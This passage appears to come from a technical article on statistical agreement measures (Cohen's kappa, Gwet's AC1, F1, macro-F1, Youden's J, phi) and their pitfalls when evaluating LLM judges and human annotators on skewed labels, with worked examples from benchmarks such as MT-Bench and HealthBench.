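The annotators agree on 85 items in both cases, but kappa is less than half as high when most labels are "yes". Two annotators who say "yes" 90% and 85% of the time would be expected to agree on 78 items by chance, so their agreement can exceed chance by at most 22 items. It exceeds chance by 7, which gives a kappa of 7/22, or about 0.32.

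Skewed labels also make estimates of kappa less precise. The margin of error for kappa is roughly the margin for observed agreement divided by 1 − p_e. With 100 items and p_o at 0.85, the 95% margin for observed agreement is ±0.07. The margin for kappa is then about ±0.14 for the balanced table and ±0.32 for the skewed one, where the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.64.

A more extreme case comes from *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarised each one. Two tax-law experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5. On form, they agreed exactly on 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Both raters here were people, but the same thing happens when one annotator is a program.

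If the experts used only 4s and 5s, the published averages of 4.86 and 4.93 mean that one expert gave four 4s and the other gave two. Since there were six 4s and six disagreements, the experts never gave the same summary a 4. These counts reproduce the reported kappa of −0.11, with p_o = 0.786 and p_e = 0.806.

The negative kappa doesn't show that the experts disagreed systematically. If they had assigned their 4s at random, there would have been a 73% chance that no summary got a 4 from both. If they had both given a 4 to just one summary, kappa would have been 0.26. The 28 ratings show that both experts liked nearly all the summaries, but provide almost no evidence of whether the experts could agree on which ones were worse.

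Kappa-type coefficients are equally fragile with many more labels. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) checked whether LLM judges reached the same verdict on the same response in six languages. When judging whether responses to 300 requests on matters such as financial advice were refusals, each of three judges had raw agreement across languages of about 99.9%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.00 for the other two.

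The difference probably comes from a few labels. A judge that answered "refusal" only once in 1,800 labels would have an agreement of 99.89% and an alpha of 0.00, as reported for the two judges. A judge would have an alpha of 0.86 if it called one response a refusal in all six languages and another in only one. Neither alpha is a reliable measure of how consistently a model recognises refusals, because the test contained almost none.

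### Whether a low kappa on skewed labels is a fault

Critics consider kappa defective because it can be near zero even when annotators almost always agree. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort 6,675 harmful prompts into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. Fleiss' kappa was 0.77 overall, but it was close to zero or slightly negative on four of the eight collections of prompts. In those four, over 99% of prompts were requests for code by majority vote, and average agreement per prompt ranged from 85% to 99%. Young and Moody consider kappa misleading for these collections and report average agreement instead.

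The five models were clearly capable of the task. A different panel of five had labelled some of the same prompts earlier, and Cohen's kappa between the two panels' majority labels was 0.95 on the 3,031 prompts where both had chosen one of the two categories. The near-zero values alone could wrongly suggest that the models were guessing.

Another objection is that kappa subtracts too much agreement as chance. Its p_e is the agreement expected if all the labels were independent of the items, but Gwet argues in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that annotators label the easy items correctly and may guess only on the hard ones, which are usually a minority.

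Kappa's defenders can reply that high agreement on skewed labels is weak evidence of skill. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's skewed table, the two annotators used "no" 25 times in total, and the other annotator agreed only 10 of those times. In the balanced table, the other annotator agreed 90 times out of 105. Agreement on "no" is therefore much worse in the skewed table, which the equal p_o does not show. If "no" is the label that matters, the lower kappa is a useful warning.

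The same reasoning applies to Young and Moody's skewed collections. Average agreement of 99% shows that nearly all the prompts ask for code and that the models recognise this, but a kappa near zero shows that when one model did choose "knowledge", the others were no more likely than usual to choose it too. Kappa therefore matters to anyone relying on the models to find the rare requests for knowledge.

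Kappa's p_e can serve as a baseline, the agreement available to someone who knows only how common the labels are. An automated annotator that can't beat this baseline is useless for telling items apart, whether or not it was guessing. Kappa therefore doesn't need to describe how annotators choose labels, which weakens the objection that annotators don't really guess.

A low kappa on skewed labels is therefore mostly an advantage when testing whether a program can distinguish the items, but a drawback when predicting how often two annotators will agree, for which the observed agreement p_o is enough. Treating kappa as a fixed property of the annotator is a more serious mistake, because kappa depends on both the annotator and the set of items.

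### Gwet's AC1

Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradoxes. The idea is to remove the items on which the annotators would agree by pure chance and then ask on what share of the remaining items they agree. Nobody can tell from the labels which items were guesses, so Gwet has to estimate this from the spread of the labels. For q categories with average rates m₁ to m_q, the formula is

p_e = [m₁(1 − m₁) + … + m_q(1 − m_q)] / (q − 1)

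With two categories, the chance agreement in Gwet's AC1 is 2m(1 − m), where m is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged over the two annotators. It is largest, at 0.5, when the labels are balanced, and falls towards zero as one label's share approaches 100%. Gwet reasons that annotators who give nearly all items the same label are probably seldom in doubt. On Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables, AC1 is 0.70 for the balanced labels and 0.81 for the skewed ones, while kappa is 0.70 and 0.32.

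A drawback of AC1 is that it gives 0.91 to the annotator that always answers "no", more than it gives to either judge. Annotators who answer at random can also score highly. If two annotators each flag 5% of items at random, they will agree on 90.5% of items, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa will be about 0, but AC1 will be (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.90, because the formula treats lopsided labels as a sign of certainty, even though every label here was a guess. Menzner and Leidner point out this property and note that the S coefficient shares it.

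Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain that the two coefficients differ because kappa compares observed agreement with an expected rate of agreement, whereas AC1 compares it with an expected rate of disagreement. For yes/no labels, AC1's expected rate (p_e) is one minus the p_e of Scott's pi. If observed agreement stays the same while the labels become more skewed, kappa falls and AC1 rises. When annotators' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0, but AC1 can be positive or negative. Vach and Gerke conclude that researchers shouldn't substitute one for the other or describe AC1 values in the terms used for kappa.

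Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is a practical advantage when samples are small. But however stable it is, a coefficient that gives the highest score to the annotator that never flags anything is the wrong choice for deciding whether an automated annotator can find rare violations.

Gwet's AC2, the version for ordered ratings, can make agreement look even higher. Piccioli and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.98 for the ratings that had a kappa of −0.11. Unweighted AC1 would be about 0.77. The rest of the increase comes from quadratic weights, which count a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as about 94% agreement. The experts' ratings of form were probably all 4s and 5s, so their only disagreements would have counted as almost perfect agreement.

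Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting p_o, the prevalence of each label and at least one other coefficient alongside it. This makes it harder to pick whichever figure looks best and lets readers see why the coefficients differ.

### The marginals paradox

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox arises when the two annotators use the labels at different rates. In the table below, a person labels 60 of 100 items "yes", and two programs, C and D, label the same items.

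| Program | Both "yes" | Only the person "yes" | Only the program "yes" | Both "no" | p_o | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| D | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Programs C and D both agree with the person on 60 items. The person says "yes" 60 times, C 70 times and D only 30 times. D's kappa is twice as high as C's, even though C's count is closer to the person's. Because D's marginals differ so much from the person's, D and the person would agree less often by chance, so the same 60 matches give a higher kappa.

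There is a good case for preferring D in this example, though many people find that perverse, since a program that says "yes" half as often as a person is presumably not applying the instructions correctly. Program C says "yes" to 75% of the items that the person labelled "yes", but also to 63% of those labelled "no", so its answers carry little information. For D the figures are 42% and 13%. D says "yes" too seldom, but its "yes" is stronger evidence that the person also said "yes". Lowering D's threshold might fix the problem, but no change that simple would help C.

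The difference in marginals also limits kappa, because an annotator that uses the labels at different rates from the reference can't match it on every item. With its present marginals, D could reach a kappa of at most 0.44, compared with 0.78 for C. The paradox is that D has lower chance agreement even though its maximum kappa is also lower.

Scott's pi shows a smaller gap between the two programs than kappa does, with 0.12 for C and 0.19 for D. The S coefficient is 0.20 for both, and AC1 reverses the order, with 0.27 for C and 0.21 for D. If the company only wanted the overall share of "yes" labels and planned no correction, C would be the better choice, because its 70% is closer to the person's 60% than D's 30% is. Kappa doesn't measure this difference in shares, so researchers should publish both sets of marginals alongside it.

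### Exact match and kappa in a test of 21 judges

Some researchers want kappa to replace accuracy as the main measure for LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest study to make this case, compared the verdicts of 21 judges released up to March 2026 with the reference labels of three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 human expert comparisons of chatbot answers. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

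On MT-Bench, the judges' exact match with the experts was 0.79 to 0.85, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and found that it averaged 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad.

Their explanation for the size of the gap doesn't fit their numbers. They say that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), so p_e is about 1/3, and that an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. Working backwards from published figures is a useful check in general:

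p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Claude Opus 4.6's exact match of 0.848 and kappa of 0.489 imply an expected chance agreement (p_e) of 0.70. With two labels, the choices would have to be far from balanced, with the judge and the experts favouring the same label and each choosing it about 82% of the time.

The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only on comparisons in which the human picked a winner, but they don't say whether kappa also leaves out human ties. If kappa includes them, a value of 0.49 with a p_e of 1/3 implies an agreement of 0.33 + 0.49 × 0.67 = 0.66, the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on MT-Bench in 2023 when they counted ties.

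This is an inference from the published numbers, but two other patterns support it. When two labels are balanced, p_e is 1/2, so kappa is 2p_o − 1 and the gap between exact match and kappa is 1 − p_o. The table compares this predicted gap with the reported gaps.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Predicted gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 0.79 | 21 points | 24 points |
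| RewardBench | 0.91 | 9 points | 10 points |

The prediction works well for the two benchmarks whose references have no ties and fails badly for MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha equals kappa to three decimals for every judge on RewardBench, but is lower than kappa for every judge on MT-Bench. Since alpha is almost identical to Scott's pi, it falls below kappa when the judge and the reference use the labels at different rates. This would happen if the experts often declared ties and the judges seldom did.

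If so, correcting for chance accounts for less than half of the gap on MT-Bench, and the rest comes from including ties. A judge with an exact match of 0.85 would have a kappa of about 0.70 on the comparisons that have a winner. The lower figure of 0.49 shows that judges and experts often disagree about which answers are equally good, but not that most of their agreement on clear winners was luck.

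If both annotators use the labels at similar rates, chance agreement (p_e) is lowest when all labels are equally common and approaches 1 as one label takes over. Norman and colleagues write the opposite, that balanced labels raise chance agreement. The gap shrinks from JudgeBench to RewardBench mainly because the judges are right more often on RewardBench. RewardBench's standard setup is an extreme case of imbalance, because it always puts the chosen response first and so every reference label is the same. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 for every judge, however good. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the order of the responses.

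Their other findings don't depend on what explains the gap. Judges that do well on one benchmark can do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. These comparisons are sound because all the judges within a benchmark are scored against the same reference labels. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the same models might score higher in normal use.

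They also used alpha to measure whether judges gave the same verdict when run again. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha of the judges tested this way, 0.99 on MT-Bench. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and on JudgeBench its kappa with the reference was only 0.29. Even with chance correction, alpha here compared the judge only with itself, so it counted a repeated bias as agreement.

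### Verbal thresholds

Many papers translate kappa into words, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered the scale as an aid to discussion and acknowledged that it was arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The scale is not based on any study of what happens when people use labels of a given quality, but it is still widely used. For example, Young and Moody call their overall kappa of 0.77 "substantial", and Norman and colleagues describe 0.48 as "moderate".

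The other common rule comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who worked in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. He advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. He also held that the threshold should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. In 1996 Jean Carletta recommended kappa to computational linguists and cited the same cut-offs. Researchers have since repeated them as a rule for kappa too, often without Krippendorff's advice about consequences.

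Landis and Koch call a coefficient of 0.65 "substantial", while Krippendorff considers it too low even for tentative conclusions. A larger problem is that the same annotator can pass or fail a fixed cut-off depending on the data. In the next table, the true and false positive rates of the company's judges are fixed and only the prevalence of violations changes.

| Prevalence | Judge A | Judge B |
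|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.18 (slight) | 0.23 (fair) |
| 8.3% | 0.38 (fair) | 0.42 (moderate) |
| 50% | 0.61 (substantial) | 0.49 (moderate) |

Judge A's kappa rises from "slight" to "substantial" even though its error rate on each kind of response stays the same. To reach 0.61 at a prevalence of 2.7% with the same recall, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 14.5% to about 1.9%. A team could raise kappa far more easily by testing on a balanced sample. The ranking of the judges also changes at a prevalence of about 15%, so kappa from a balanced test can be higher for the judge that is worse at identifying rare violations.

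A cut-off for one coefficient is even less meaningful when applied to another. The annotator that always answers "no" would have an AC1 that counts as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Some of the critics James describes propose replacing fixed thresholds with the agreement that researchers reach when they repeat the annotation with other people. A survey of 591 language datasets found that many researchers report kappa without considering label imbalance or sample size.

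Human agreement on the same items is a much better benchmark for a judge's kappa than a general scale with labels such as "moderate". In the original MT-Bench study, two experts agreed on 63% to 67% of votes when ties counted. With a p_e of 1/3, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50, so a judge with a kappa of 0.49 agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

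## F1, balanced accuracy and rare labels

Many researchers who study rare labels report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one chosen label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. An annotator with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. With "violation" as the chosen label, Judge A has an F1 of 126/279 = 0.45, Judge B has an F1 of 94/199 = 0.47, and the annotator that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0.

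### What F1 counts

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the total number of "yes" labels from the judge and the reference. Judge A flags 196 responses and the reference contains 83 violations, so the total is 279. F1 is the share of these labels that match a "yes" from the other side. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) lists F1 under an older name, the proportion of positive agreement.

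True negatives don't appear in the F1 formula. If the company added 10,000 harmless greetings to its test set and Judge A flagged none of them, the judge's accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.99, but its F1 would still be 0.45.

Swapping the two annotators leaves F1 unchanged, because precision and recall trade places. *RLIMS-P*, a paper about a tool that searches biology articles for information on proteins, relied on this when it measured how well two curators agreed on 34 abstracts, since either curator could serve as the reference. But F1 doesn't show whether an annotator flags too many items or too few. An annotator with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.76 has the same F1 as one with the figures reversed, but the first flags more than twice as many items as the reference and the second fewer than half as many.

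Swapping the positive and negative labels changes F1. If "acceptable" is the positive label, F1 is 0.91 for Judge A, 0.94 for Judge B and 0.96 for the annotator that always answers "no". An F1 score therefore can't be interpreted unless the study states which label is positive.

### The always-"yes" baseline

An annotator that flags every item has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). No other way of labelling without looking at the items has a higher expected F1. In the table, each judge's true and false positive rates stay fixed and only the prevalence changes.

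| Prevalence | Always "yes" | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

An F1 of 0.6 is about four times the baseline of labelling every item positive when prevalence is 8.3%, but it is below that baseline at 50% and far below it at 90%. This is one reason nobody can say in general whether 0.6 is good enough. Of the Bluesky posts that the network's moderation service had already acted on, 83.7% were unsafe, so a program that called every post unsafe would have had an F1 of 0.91.

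When violations are common, both judges have a lower F1 than an annotator that doesn't read the responses, even though they can tell violations from acceptable responses. This is because F1 doesn't count the acceptable responses they label correctly. Choosing the rarer label as the positive one avoids this problem.

### When true negatives can't be counted

F1 ignores true negatives, which is an advantage in tasks where nobody knows how many there are. *F-measure* (Evans, 2025) describes two examples from a 2005 paper by George Hripcsak and Adam Rothschild. When two people search the internet for documents on a topic, they can count the documents that both found and those that only one found, but not those that neither found. When two people mark passages in a text, they can't count the passages that neither marked, because a text can be divided into passages in countless ways.

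Accuracy and kappa both need that missing count. Hripcsak and Rothschild showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows. For yes/no labels, kappa can be written as

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for kappa by TN and letting TN grow without limit removes every term that lacks a TN. The numerator becomes 2TP and the denominator becomes (TP + FP) + (TP + FN), which gives 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or F1. Two people who mark a few passages at random in a very long text will almost never mark the same one, so there is almost no chance agreement on "yes" to subtract.

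Kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows. Evans checks this with an example that has 227 true positives, 192 true negatives, and 81 disagreements, 31 in one direction and 50 in the other. Kappa is 0.675 and F1 is 0.849. With about 40,000 true negatives and the other counts unchanged, kappa rises to 0.848 while F1 stays the same.

Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, derived the same limit for medical images. Two radiologists examined full-body scans of 84 children and listed every lesion they saw. Both found 173 of the lesions, and only one of them found another 76. Kappa depends on how many places in each child's body count as possible sites:

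| Possible sites per child | Sites that neither radiologist marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that somebody marked | 0 | −0.13 |
| 17 | 1,179 | 0.789 |
| 95 | 7,731 | 0.815 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.820 |

Once the number of sites is realistic, its exact value has little effect on kappa, and F1 is a good substitute. Reducing each scan to a single yes or no raises kappa to 0.92, but only because radiologists who find different lesions in the same child then count as agreeing.

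F1 for marked text also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a person marks "Dr Anna Smith" as a name and the program marks "Anna Smith". If only exact matches count, the program has one false positive and one false negative, and its F1 is 0. If overlapping passages count as a match, its F1 is 1. Studies need to report which rule they used.

### Macro-F1 and its two formulas

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. For yes/no tasks, this removes the need to choose a positive label. Vanbelle and colleagues show that accuracy is also an average of the two F1 scores, but weighted by how often the annotators use each label. For Judge A, accuracy weights the F1 for "acceptable" at 86% and the F1 for "violation" at 14%, while macro-F1 weights each at 50%.

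Macro-F1 weights all labels equally, but it still depends on prevalence because each label's F1 score does. The name is also ambiguous, because researchers use it for two different formulas (Opitz and Burst, 2019, *Macro F1 and Macro F1*). One averages the labels' F1 scores. The other averages precision and recall over the labels and takes the harmonic mean of those two averages.

| Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
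|---|---|---|
| Average of the F1 scores | 0.681 | 0.707 |
| F1 of the averages | 0.719 | 0.712 |

The two formulas rank the company's judges differently. The F1 of the average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, and it can be almost 0.5 higher. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a program labels 10,200 items and gets 200 right. The average of its F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 of its averages is 0.50, because each label has either perfect precision or perfect recall. Opitz and Burst recommend the average of the F1 scores.

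Many papers don't state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) examined 42 classification contests from SemEval, an annual event in language processing. Macro-F1 was the most common measure, but only 24% of the contest papers gave a formula for their measure, and 74% gave either no reason for choosing it or only a stock phrase. One team reported tuning its system for one version of macro-F1 while the organisers scored it on the other.

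### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. GPT-4.1 decides which of a list of criteria each response meets, and OpenAI used macro-F1 to compare these decisions with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the comparison covered 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 combinations of response and criterion, and that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 and got 0.707.

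Physicians chose "met" in 77% of their judgments. A grader that always answered "met" would have had an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.87 for "met", but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. A grader that answered at random, choosing "met" 77% of the time, would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.50. Macro-F1 was therefore a much better choice here than accuracy or the F1 for "met".

The physicians' own score is a more useful comparison. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that trains medical language models, ran the check on another grader, Gemma-4-31B. The model scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues. The physicians' average combines very different scores for the two labels. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items, most of which had two graders. This implies an F1 of roughly 0.85 for "met" and 0.5 for "not met", so physicians often disagree about which responses fall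 short.

Macro-F1 scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items and had a macro-F1 of 0.756. Physicians in the original HealthBench agreed slightly more often but had a lower macro-F1, probably because most HealthBench labels were "met", whereas the Japanese labels were split almost evenly, as the reported kappa of 0.512 suggests.

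The HealthBench check also covers only part of the grader's work. It uses 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, but most criteria are specific to one conversation. In the audit of Google's summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria that the grader applied were specific. Graders with similar macro-F1 can also give different benchmark scores. The grader in *MeditronFO* had nearly the same macro-F1 as GPT-4.1, but it scored one of OpenAI's models 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported, and 6.4 points lower on the general criteria. The project attributes these gaps to the grader and compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

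Later medical benchmarks have adopted the same measure, including *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026). *LiveMedBench* had two physicians and the grader rate 50 cases, and used the macro-F1 between the physicians to show how hard the task was. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) required its grader's macro-F1 either to reach the lower quartile of three senior physicians' scores or to have a 95% confidence interval that included their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a small sample, because fewer items give a wider interval.

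### The case for Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that F1 and macro-F1 are the wrong measures for choosing a judge when the aim is to compare models. They recommend Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, or balanced accuracy, which carries the same information:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

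Any annotator that labels blindly has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the prevalence. Opitz compared the common measures and found that only balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, didn't change with prevalence. With several categories, balanced accuracy is the average recall across them.

The argument for J has four steps:

1. A company evaluates models by comparing how often they misbehave, for example how often they violate its policy.
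2. As shown earlier, a judge with true and false positive rates TPR and FPR flags a share of TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) when the true violation rate is x.
3. If a second model's true rate is higher by Δ, the share flagged is higher by (TPR − FPR) × Δ, or J × Δ.
4. A judge with a higher J therefore preserves more of the true difference, so the company should choose the judge with the highest J.

Suppose two models have true violation rates of 8% and 12%. Judge A, with a J of 0.61, would show a difference of 2.5 percentage points, and Judge B, with a J of 0.49, a difference of 2.0 points. Both understate the true difference of 4 points, but Judge A is closer to it.

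The first three steps are sound if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. The last step is weaker because J doesn't account for how much the measured rates vary by chance. The company also has to consider that variation when its data is limited. With unlimited data, any judge with a positive J would rank the models correctly.

Collot and colleagues tested their recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges with randomly drawn error rates. They used each of four measures, calculated on a labelled test set, to pick a judge, then checked whether that judge was the best of the three at ranking the models.

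| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of model pairs that a judge puts in the right order. Balanced accuracy had the smallest loss when violations were very rare in the test set, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled.

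The simulated judges are unrealistic, however. Their true and false positive rates could each be anything from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance, meaning they flagged acceptable responses more often than violations. J is negative for such judges, but their F1 can be higher than a better judge's. On a balanced test set, a judge that flags 90% of violations and 95% of acceptable responses has an F1 of 0.63, slightly above that of a judge that flags 50% of violations and 10% of acceptable responses. A company choosing between two decent judges doesn't have to rule out judges that are worse than chance. The simulation also left out kappa, as well as phi, which best reflects chance variation.

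### The two judges under every measure

Phi is Pearson's correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. Machine learning researchers usually call it the Matthews correlation coefficient:

phi = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for unrelated labels. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over F1 and accuracy for imbalanced data.

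The company's judges rank differently depending on the measure. Judge A flags 80 more responses than Judge B, and 16 of those extra flags (20%) are correct. The last column shows what share of the extra flags would have to be correct for the two judges to tie.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Always "no" | Share needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.478 | 28% |
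| Cohen's kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 | 26% |
| F1 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0 | 24% |
| Phi | 0.427 | 0.423 | Undefined | 19.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.500 | 8.3% |

The measures differ in how many false alarms a judge can add for each extra violation it finds before its score falls. For accuracy, the limit is one. F1 rises if the share of extra flags that are right exceeds half the current F1, which for Judge B is 0.47/2, or about 24%. J rises if that share exceeds the prevalence, so at a prevalence of 8.3% the limit is eleven false alarms per violation. If violations made up 1% of responses, the limit for J would be 99, which might well be too many for a company whose staff have to read every flagged response.

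Which judge scores higher also depends on prevalence for every measure except J and balanced accuracy. With fixed error rates, Judge A overtakes Judge B at a prevalence of about 7% for phi, 11% for F1 and 15% for macro-F1. The corresponding figures given earlier were 15% for kappa and 27% for accuracy.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) objects to balanced accuracy because it can be high when most flags are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator has a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 on data with very few positives, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.97. At a prevalence of 1%, five out of six of its flags would be false alarms, and its phi would be 0.40. The paper also acknowledges the case for J, which is that if the prevalence in the test set is arbitrary, a measure that depends on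 it is a poor guide to how the annotator will perform on other data.

With several categories, balanced accuracy can also hide weak performance on one of them. In a tweet sentiment contest that Opitz reanalysed, one of the two winners correctly labelled 88%, 51% and 65% of the tweets in the three categories, while the fifth-placed system correctly labelled 70%, 64% and 67%. The winner's balanced accuracy was about one point higher, but someone who needs reliable results in every category might prefer the other system.

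Rare labels also make J uncertain. Each judge's recall is estimated from only 83 violations. If the judges' errors were independent, the 95% interval for Judge A's lead of 0.12 would run from about −0.02 to 0.27. The judges labelled the same responses, so the true interval may be narrower, but the published counts don't show which responses they labelled differently.

### Signal and noise in a comparison of models

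Suppose the company collects n responses from each of two models whose violation rates differ by a small amount Δ. The signal is the expected difference in the share flagged, J × Δ. The noise is the standard error of that difference, about √(2β(1 − β)/n), where β is the share of all responses that the judge flags. Judge A's signal is 25% stronger than Judge B's, but its noise is 24% greater because it flags more responses.

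Chicco and colleagues derive the relationship between phi and J, where π is the prevalence:

phi = J × √[π(1 − π) / (β(1 − β))]

Substituting this into the ratio of signal to noise gives

signal / noise = phi × Δ × √[n / (2π(1 − π))]

Phi is the only part of this expression that depends on the judge. For small differences, the judge with the higher phi at the given prevalence is therefore better, and Judge A's advantage shrinks from 25% to less than 1%.

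The number of responses needed grows with 1/phi². To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 7.3% and 9.3%, the company would need roughly the following numbers:

| Labels | Responses per model |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 3,000 |
| Judge A | 16,400 |
| Judge B | 16,700 |

This rule agrees with a calculation for a clinical trial. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considered using a program to detect whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with their patients. With perfect labels, the trial's 2,512 patients would have been enough to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. If the program had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the smallest detectable difference would still have been under 10 points. The rule gives 9.3 points, because such a program has a phi of 0.58 at the assumed rate of 33.5%, and 5.4/0.58 is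 9.3.

Collot and colleagues' second example turns out differently from the first. Two judges label 1,000 responses, of which 200 are violations. One flags 50 of the violations and 20 acceptable responses, and the other flags 40 violations and nothing else. J is 0.225 for the first judge and 0.200 for the second, so they prefer the first. But phi is 0.35 for the first judge and 0.41 for the second. At that prevalence, the judge they prefer would need about a third more responses than the other to detect the same small difference.

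Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't change this ranking. The correction divides the measured difference by J, which restores its expected size but increases the noise by the same factor. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens the interval further. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a program to check whether the pages cited in Google's AI summaries supported their statements. The program classified 47.1% of statements as supported, with a 95% interval of 46.1% to 48.2%. Its J was 0.67, estimated from only 100 statements that people had checked. Correction raised the estimate to 56.7% and widened the interval to between 45.3% and 68.6%.

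Phi also determines how many human labels a judge can save. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human labels. At 0.4, a set of human labels combined with the judge's labels is as useful as a set about 1.5 times as large without a judge. The squared phi is 0.18 for both of the company's judges, so even with unlimited automated labels, 500 human labels would be as useful as about 610 without a judge.

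J still has a practical advantage, because a team can measure it on a test set with any mix of labels. Phi measured on a balanced test set would be misleading, at 0.62 for Judge A and 0.53 for Judge B. But a team that knows a judge's true and false positive rates can use the formula above to calculate phi for the prevalence it expects in use. At a prevalence of 2.7%, phi is 0.27 for Judge A and 0.28 for Judge B.

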